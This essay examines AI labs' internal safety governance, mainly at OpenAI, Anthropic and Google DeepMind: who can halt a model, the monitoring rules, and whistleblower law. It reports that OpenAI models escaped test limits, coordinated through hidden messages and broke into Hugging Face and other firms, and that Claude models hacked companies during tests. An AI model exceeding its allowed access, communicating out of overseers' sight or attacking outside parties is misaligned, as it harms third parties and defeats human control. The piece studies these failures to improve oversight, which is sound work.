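At OpenAI, employees test a new model and managers decide what to do with it before the board's committee can review the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for these earlier steps. The first version, adopted in December 2023, set out the role of the Preparedness team, which the company had announced that October, and created a Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, two months before its models attacked another company.

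### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

The framework covers three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has two danger levels. A "high" model makes an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "critical" model creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

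Suppose a new model does very well in hacking tests. The testers send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, which judges whether the model has reached either level. If it has, the group receives a second report, which covers the planned safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then ask for more tests, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen.

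```
Board's Safety and Security Committee    can reverse the decision
└── Chief executive or delegate          decides, and accepts any remaining risk
    └── Safety Advisory Group            recommends
        └── Testers                      report on abilities and safeguards
```

The group has no veto. The framework says it cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can decide without waiting for its advice. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the published framework does not name the members. The group has expertise and good access, but little independence from the person it advises. At NASA, by comparison, a programme manager who wants to accept a risk to life needs the agreement of the technical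 authority.

Formally, those who want to release a dangerous model bear the burden of proof, because the group should recommend release only if it is confident in the safeguards. But the chief executive can accept the remaining risk anyway. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more careful than the rival.

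Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and may report breaches of the framework. The framework does not entitle them to an answer from the chief executive on a technical disagreement, whereas a formal dissent at NASA can require one from the administrator.

Most of these rules concern releases. OpenAI can review a model earlier if it might be dangerous during development, and the group has a fast track for urgent risks. But the framework's decision-making rules do not specify who can stop a test already running. This mattered in July 2026 because the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

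### The teams that OpenAI broke up

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that Sutskever left in May 2024, and that Leike and several other safety staff followed. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research harder and harder. He added that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

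OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of its computing power, but his complaint suggests that the team still had to compete for it with groups building products. NASA's shuttle safety staff had been in a similar position, because they depended on money from the shuttle programme.

Two other teams had less to do with approving models. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for more powerful AI. OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that neither the company nor the world was ready. OpenAI formed Mission Alignment in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, and disbanded it in February 2026 in what it called a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and has since left.

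The Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for someone to lead this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams.

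OpenAI denies this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" in a statement that TNW added to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Scandinaro now studies the consequences of self-improving AI. The two sides agree that different people now handle different dangers, but disagree about whether those people still form a team.

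TNW counted Preparedness as the third safety team OpenAI had disbanded, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Most of the staff moved to other teams and the disbanded teams had very different jobs, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI was doing less safety work. Losing Preparedness would matter most because that team judged models before their release. But its reported break-up came after the July attack, so the break-up cannot explain why OpenAI missed the warnings.

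### Four alarms before the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got onto the internet without permission during hacking tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of several others. OpenAI did not realise its own models had done this until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

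People or monitoring tools inside the company had raised an alarm at least four times before the break-in.

| When | Who raised it | Who received it | Who could stop the test | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees of undisclosed rank, by e-mail | Top executives | The executives | Replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could come out on time |
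| Late May | An internal team that saw unauthorised behaviour | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No response disclosed |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | On-call responders | Unclear, though the responders gave advice on it | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after a service had failed | Security responders and the leaders above them | The security staff, in practice | Interrupted the tests, made repairs and resumed on 7 July |

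The employees' e-mails are the clearest case of executives overruling a warning. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that the two employees worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied by citing the release schedule, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The executives' reply does not show whether they thought the danger was small or the schedule mattered more.

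The Times did not identify the executives. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The existence of those channels does not answer the complaint, because these employees had already reached top executives.

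They had also identified the right weakness. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the attack, but even a weaker monitor might have prompted someone to investigate.

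OpenAI had faced complaints about security and pressure on testing time before. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Those five people spoke after OpenAI had found a recording device in an executive meeting room, and their complaints were not specifically about testing models. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* described an earlier Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests to stay ahead of its competitors.

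The warning in late May was more specific. An internal team saw a model leaving messages for other copies of itself, which it was not supposed to do, and saw models using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has admitted "weaknesses" in how it passed on such warning signs, but has not said what the team did with the information or whether anyone on the team could have stopped the work.

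On 27 June the monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the models were using a shared service to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", but Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, writes that they "determined" this. The difference matters a little because, if they only advised, somebody else accepted the advice, and OpenAI hasn't said who.

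The responders' judgement looks worse now than it may have that day. Models taking a hacking test are supposed to hack things, so odd traffic from one could easily seem normal, as burned O-rings came to seem normal to NASA's engineers. It would help to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the responders had found models working together in a way nobody had authorised, which was a good reason to ask more questions even if each step looked like part of the test.

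The alarm on 5 July was heeded. The models had overloaded the shared service, and this time responders found a serious intrusion. They took the service offline, cancelled the models' credentials and rebuilt the service. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not know about the message exchange or understand its importance, although the May team had seen it and the on-call staff had found it again eight days earlier. The tests restarted on 7 July, and the models had internet access again the next day.

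A clear right to stop the test might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted the tests in July but restarted them because the people in charge thought the problem was an ordinary security fault. They lacked information that two other groups of employees already had. An order to stop on 27 June would probably have helped only if it had lasted until somebody combined the two groups' observations.

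Employees do not seem to have been afraid to speak up before July 2026. Korbak and colleagues, the three fired safety researchers, wrote that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and they have no obvious reason to flatter the company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking about safety and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

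Most of what is public about May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models behaved, but only between 7 and 13 July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders know that the responders advised against stopping the test, but not what they thought the risk was or whether anyone argued with them.

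### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

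OpenAI also now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which its stronger models can use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the system now pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

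The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert that nobody can explain stops the work, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The rule still depends on the monitor rating the alert as severe and on people doing what the company expects. OpenAI says it is building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

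OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Heeding the two employees who worried about monitoring before the attack would therefore have taken more computing as well as time, though this does not excuse the reply they received.

OpenAI's response to Astra was milder than the wording of its framework. Once a model reaches the critical level for hacking, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company slowed Astra's development and paused many Astra projects, but continued those that met its new security rules. It could argue that in mid-August it knew only that Astra might be at the critical level, and that the new rules were the required safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September.

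Even so, OpenAI heeded its testers' finding about Astra, whereas its executives had responded to the earlier e-mails with little more than a deadline. The testers could point to a written threshold and a public promise about what would happen when a model reached it, while the two employees had only their judgement that monitoring was inadequate. The attack had also become public in between. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement listed the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold would have been enough without the embarrassment. TNW noted that OpenAI did not say who had made the decision.

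### Separate safety teams or embedded ones

People who want a separate safety team can point to the weeks before the attack, when different groups at OpenAI knew about the messages, the internet access and the intrusion, but no one combined what they knew in time. A separate team with its own manager could collect such observations from the whole company. Its members would also be freer to recommend delaying a product than people who report to that product's manager. If the team cleared a dangerous model, employees and regulators would know whom to ask about it.

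OpenAI's own corrective measures partly support this view. The company wrote in its technical report that unexpected model behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. It is therefore centralising its response to such incidents. If the Financial Times is right about Preparedness, OpenAI dispersed its risk-assessment staff within weeks of deciding to centralise that response.

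The case for embedding safety staff in product and research groups is that they see problems sooner and can help fix them. The people closest to a model know which results are strange. TNW describes the risk that a central team becomes a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". An embedded researcher can object while a colleague is still designing a test, when a change may take an afternoon.

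In 2025, a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found worrying signs among heavy users of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and the idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Researchers who sat with the product team might have got the prompt built sooner. But some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and an embedded researcher could have come to agree.

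The main danger of embedding safety researchers is that the same manager sets the release date and their bonuses. OpenAI says the leaders for each kind of danger now report to Jain rather than to a product manager, which may avoid some of this. In September, Jain's colleagues held back GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns. This is some evidence that objections could still have an effect after the reorganisation, though OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny by then.

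The best arrangement probably depends on the kind of warning. Someone has to be close to a test to notice that a model is behaving oddly, and the team that noticed in May may well have been. But someone who needs the results soon is badly placed to decide whether the test should continue. The Navy's submarine programme keeps inspectors in the shipyards but lets engineers outside the programme manager's control refuse a waiver. Moving researchers between teams at OpenAI would not by itself give anyone similar power. An equivalent would be embedded staff who could report directly to a separate safety office, which could stop a test without asking the people running it.

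### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

David Robinson, who led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this was no longer good enough for systems as capable as those it was building. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson cited the July attack as an example. Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next.

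Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do". His argument holds even if nobody at OpenAI was reckless. The on-call responders of 27 June may have made a reasonable guess, but a well-designed system would have stayed safe even if that guess was wrong.

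OpenAI accepts part of this. Its technical report recommends overlapping and independent protections, so that no single failure is decisive. In reply to Robinson, the company said it was tightening security around research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The remaining dispute is mostly about pace, since protections take time to build and test, and each new model may be able to get past the old ones.

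The comparison has limits. A nuclear operator runs largely the same reactor for decades and knows a lot about how it can fail. An AI company may test several new models in a year, and it runs some of those tests because it does not know what the models can do. Nuclear operators also learned part of their caution from accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants.

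These differences make it harder to copy a nuclear plant's rules, but they don't justify trial and error. The less a company knows about how its technology will fail, the more reason it has to limit the damage from each unexpected failure. OpenAI can correct an unhelpful chatbot after customers complain, but the error in its test also harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

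## Who can stop a model at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two people decide whether a model is safe enough. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources and handles reports that somebody has broken the policy. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it.

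On paper, Anthropic's officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. The officer can apparently block a model that the chief executive wants to release, although Anthropic's policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

The officer has high rank but little independence. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post from another co-founder in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The person judging the models was therefore also a leader of the research that produced them. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the November 2026 offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion, of which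 the founder would keep about $4 billion. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost that founder about $400 million.

Naval Reactors also made one person responsible for both progress and safety, and it worked well. An officer with Kaplan's rank understands the models, hears about problems early and is hard to push aside. But unlike the Navy's director, who had no stake in the shipyard, Kaplan owns part of Anthropic.

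### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented case of a safety finding that changed a release. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required the company to replace its ordinary safeguards with a stronger set, called ASL-3, unless it could show that a model was far enough from certain dangerous abilities.

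In one trial described in Opus 4's system card, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored 63 per cent, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It released Opus 4 with filters that blocked help with such weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model.

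Anthropic heeded the warning by changing the terms of the release rather than stopping it. This was easier because the company had started early and these safeguards were almost ready. Its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026), includes plans for them from October 2024, seven months before the release.

Anthropic had delayed a model outright before that. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, and later explained that it had put safety research first and did not want to speed up the race between AI companies. The delay was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. But Anthropic held the model back because of the effect on competitors, not because someone had found a fault in it.

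As models improved, it became harder to show that they were far from a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole system two weeks later.

### What the February 2026 revision changed

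Anthropic had previously committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In the revision of 24 February, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

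Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. It remains free to pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

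The company argues that a careful developer who stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer study the most advanced models. This argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can use it. If three laboratories each conclude that they add little to the danger created by the other two, all three will continue development.

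Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If a comparison with other developers plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. In all other cases, Amodei and the officer decide and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The extra approval therefore applies where the argument for going ahead is easiest to abuse. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role.

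### The trust after the stock market listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a plan for the trust to gain this power in stages. In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

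Critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company had to disclose much more before it listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what:

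| Class of share | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1 per cent of almost all other votes, including those for the remaining directors |
| A | The public, and the founders individually | The other 49.9 per cent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

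The trust kept its power to choose most of the board, and its share has no expiry date. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so selling is almost their only way to punish the company for a delay. The people who could override the trust now work at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can do so together. The founders' special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

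The trust cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model, except by refusing to approve a Risk Report that relies on comparisons with competitors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release in other cases, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule Amodei, or replace directors until the board was willing to overrule him. A step that drastic can go badly, as it did when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

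In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust some smaller powers, which may prove more useful. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, commission an outside review of a Risk Report if they ask for one, and get their approval of the reviewers.

The trustees may need the help, because they come from outside the AI industry. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not one for AI safety. That seems a fair description of the trustees' careers, though outsiders are also less likely to share the industry's assumptions.

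### How Anthropic's staff can object

Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board on such reports every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

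All these reports concern breaches of the policy, so an employee who believes a model is dangerous but agrees that the company followed its procedures has no breach to report. The February revision probably made this situation more common, because the company can miss a nonbinding goal without breaching the policy.

Such an employee can still comment on a draft Risk Report. Amodei and the officer must send the internal feedback to the board and the trust along with their decision, so a manager who dislikes an objection should not be able to keep it from either body. But nobody has to answer the objector, whereas NASA must answer an engineer who files a formal dissent.

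Employees also need to see the evidence to comment usefully. Until July, all staff with ordinary security clearance received the full Risk Report. Anthropic now guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with a few parts removed. It said the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. These are good reasons, but employees who get the shortened version may miss information that would have worried them.

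### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees of senior staff. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 mentions three: its own AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, led the AGI Safety Council that year. The chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles.

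Google DeepMind has defined "critical capability levels" in areas such as hacking, at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff write a response plan, which one or more of the councils must approve. If the model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after the appropriate council accepts that argument. In September 2025 the lab extended these reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

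Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, which counts as heeding the warning, though it did not withdraw the model.

The procedure puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. But the framework lists the councils only as examples, so outsiders cannot tell which one must approve a given model or whether any has ever refused. The councils' leaders work for the company whose products they review. Google, like Anthropic, warned that it might not follow its framework if other developers did not adopt similar rules.

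Meta and xAI disclose less. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. It left the decision to unnamed senior managers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI said it intended to make particular people responsible for particular risks, but it did not name them or say whether they could refuse a release.

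The table uses those 2025 documents for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Company | Who decides | Who advises | Who can veto | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Apparently either of the two; also the board and the trust if the decision relies heavily on comparison with competitors | The board, most of which the trust elects |
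| Google DeepMind | One or more councils | Testers and the AGI Safety Council | The council reviewing the safety case | Google's management |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive to the company's board, the committee to the non-profit's |
| Meta | Unnamed senior managers | Internal and outside experts | Nobody named | Not disclosed |
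| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody named | Not disclosed |

### Warnings about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*). More than two dozen sources described models far more powerful than any the public had used, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some staff wanted to stop training, while others thought the companies could bring the models under control. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many current safety methods would stop working. Many of the sources thought executives were out of touch with the danger.

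OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, but neither promised a delay. Anthropic also said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are in two companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the sources did get their warning to the executives and were openly arguing with them. If the report is right, the dispute was over whether to believe the warning or how much weight to give it, which a better reporting channel would not settle.

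Anthropic's reply also points to a weakness in most of the vetoes in the table, which is that they apply mainly to releases. OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run internal models with safeguards switched off and before much safety testing. He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not say which.

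Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already assessed publicly. By then, its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal governance and the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. The law does not require a company to name the person responsible for safety or to give anyone a veto.

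The law is more specific about protecting whistleblowers. A company may not punish an employee who works on assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable grounds for the belief, and can report it to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

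Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. That rule could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and the three researchers it fired, in which each side gives a different reason for the dismissals.

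These provisions do not protect an engineer who works on products and notices something alarming. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal acts, but many worrying decisions are legal. Many safety concerns also fall short of a specific danger to 50 people.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign its safety and security chapter to assign responsibility for managing serious risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, for overseeing it and for independently checking that it is effective. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

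Under the code, the executive who supports and monitors risk management should not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, so a chief science officer would be a poor fit for the role. Anthropic could comply by giving the role to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it would then have two senior people in charge of safety and would need to make clear which of them could stop a model.

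The code also asks companies to tell workers about their whistleblowing policy every year and not to retaliate against anyone who goes to the authorities with concerns about serious risks. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act itself.

### Schuett's three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher who has worked at GovAI, proposed a similar division in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023). The three-lines model is common in banking. Researchers and product managers are responsible for the risks of their own work. A separate risk team advises them, sets rules and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board, not the chief executive.

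In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that AI companies most obviously lacked internal auditors. These auditors could find safety practices that did not work, give directors a more accurate picture than managers would, and receive reports from employees who did not trust their superiors. In 2026, an auditor could have found that OpenAI was not running its automated monitors on its hacking tests, without having to predict the attack.

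Roughly once a year, Anthropic pays an outside organisation for something close to an audit, which checks whether the company has followed the main procedures in its policy but not whether the results were good. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, which hardly mattered. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so they could have made a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged the risk low in both cases. An independent auditor would be most useful for checking judgements like these.

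Schuett acknowledged that auditors might slow a company down and might not understand the technology well enough, and that there was little direct evidence of their benefits. Banks that the law forced to create risk committees became no safer, which is another reason for some caution. Auditors also have no veto under this arrangement. If the chief executive and the safety officer approved a dangerous model, the auditors could tell the directors that the process had been poor, and the directors would have to decide whether to stop the model.
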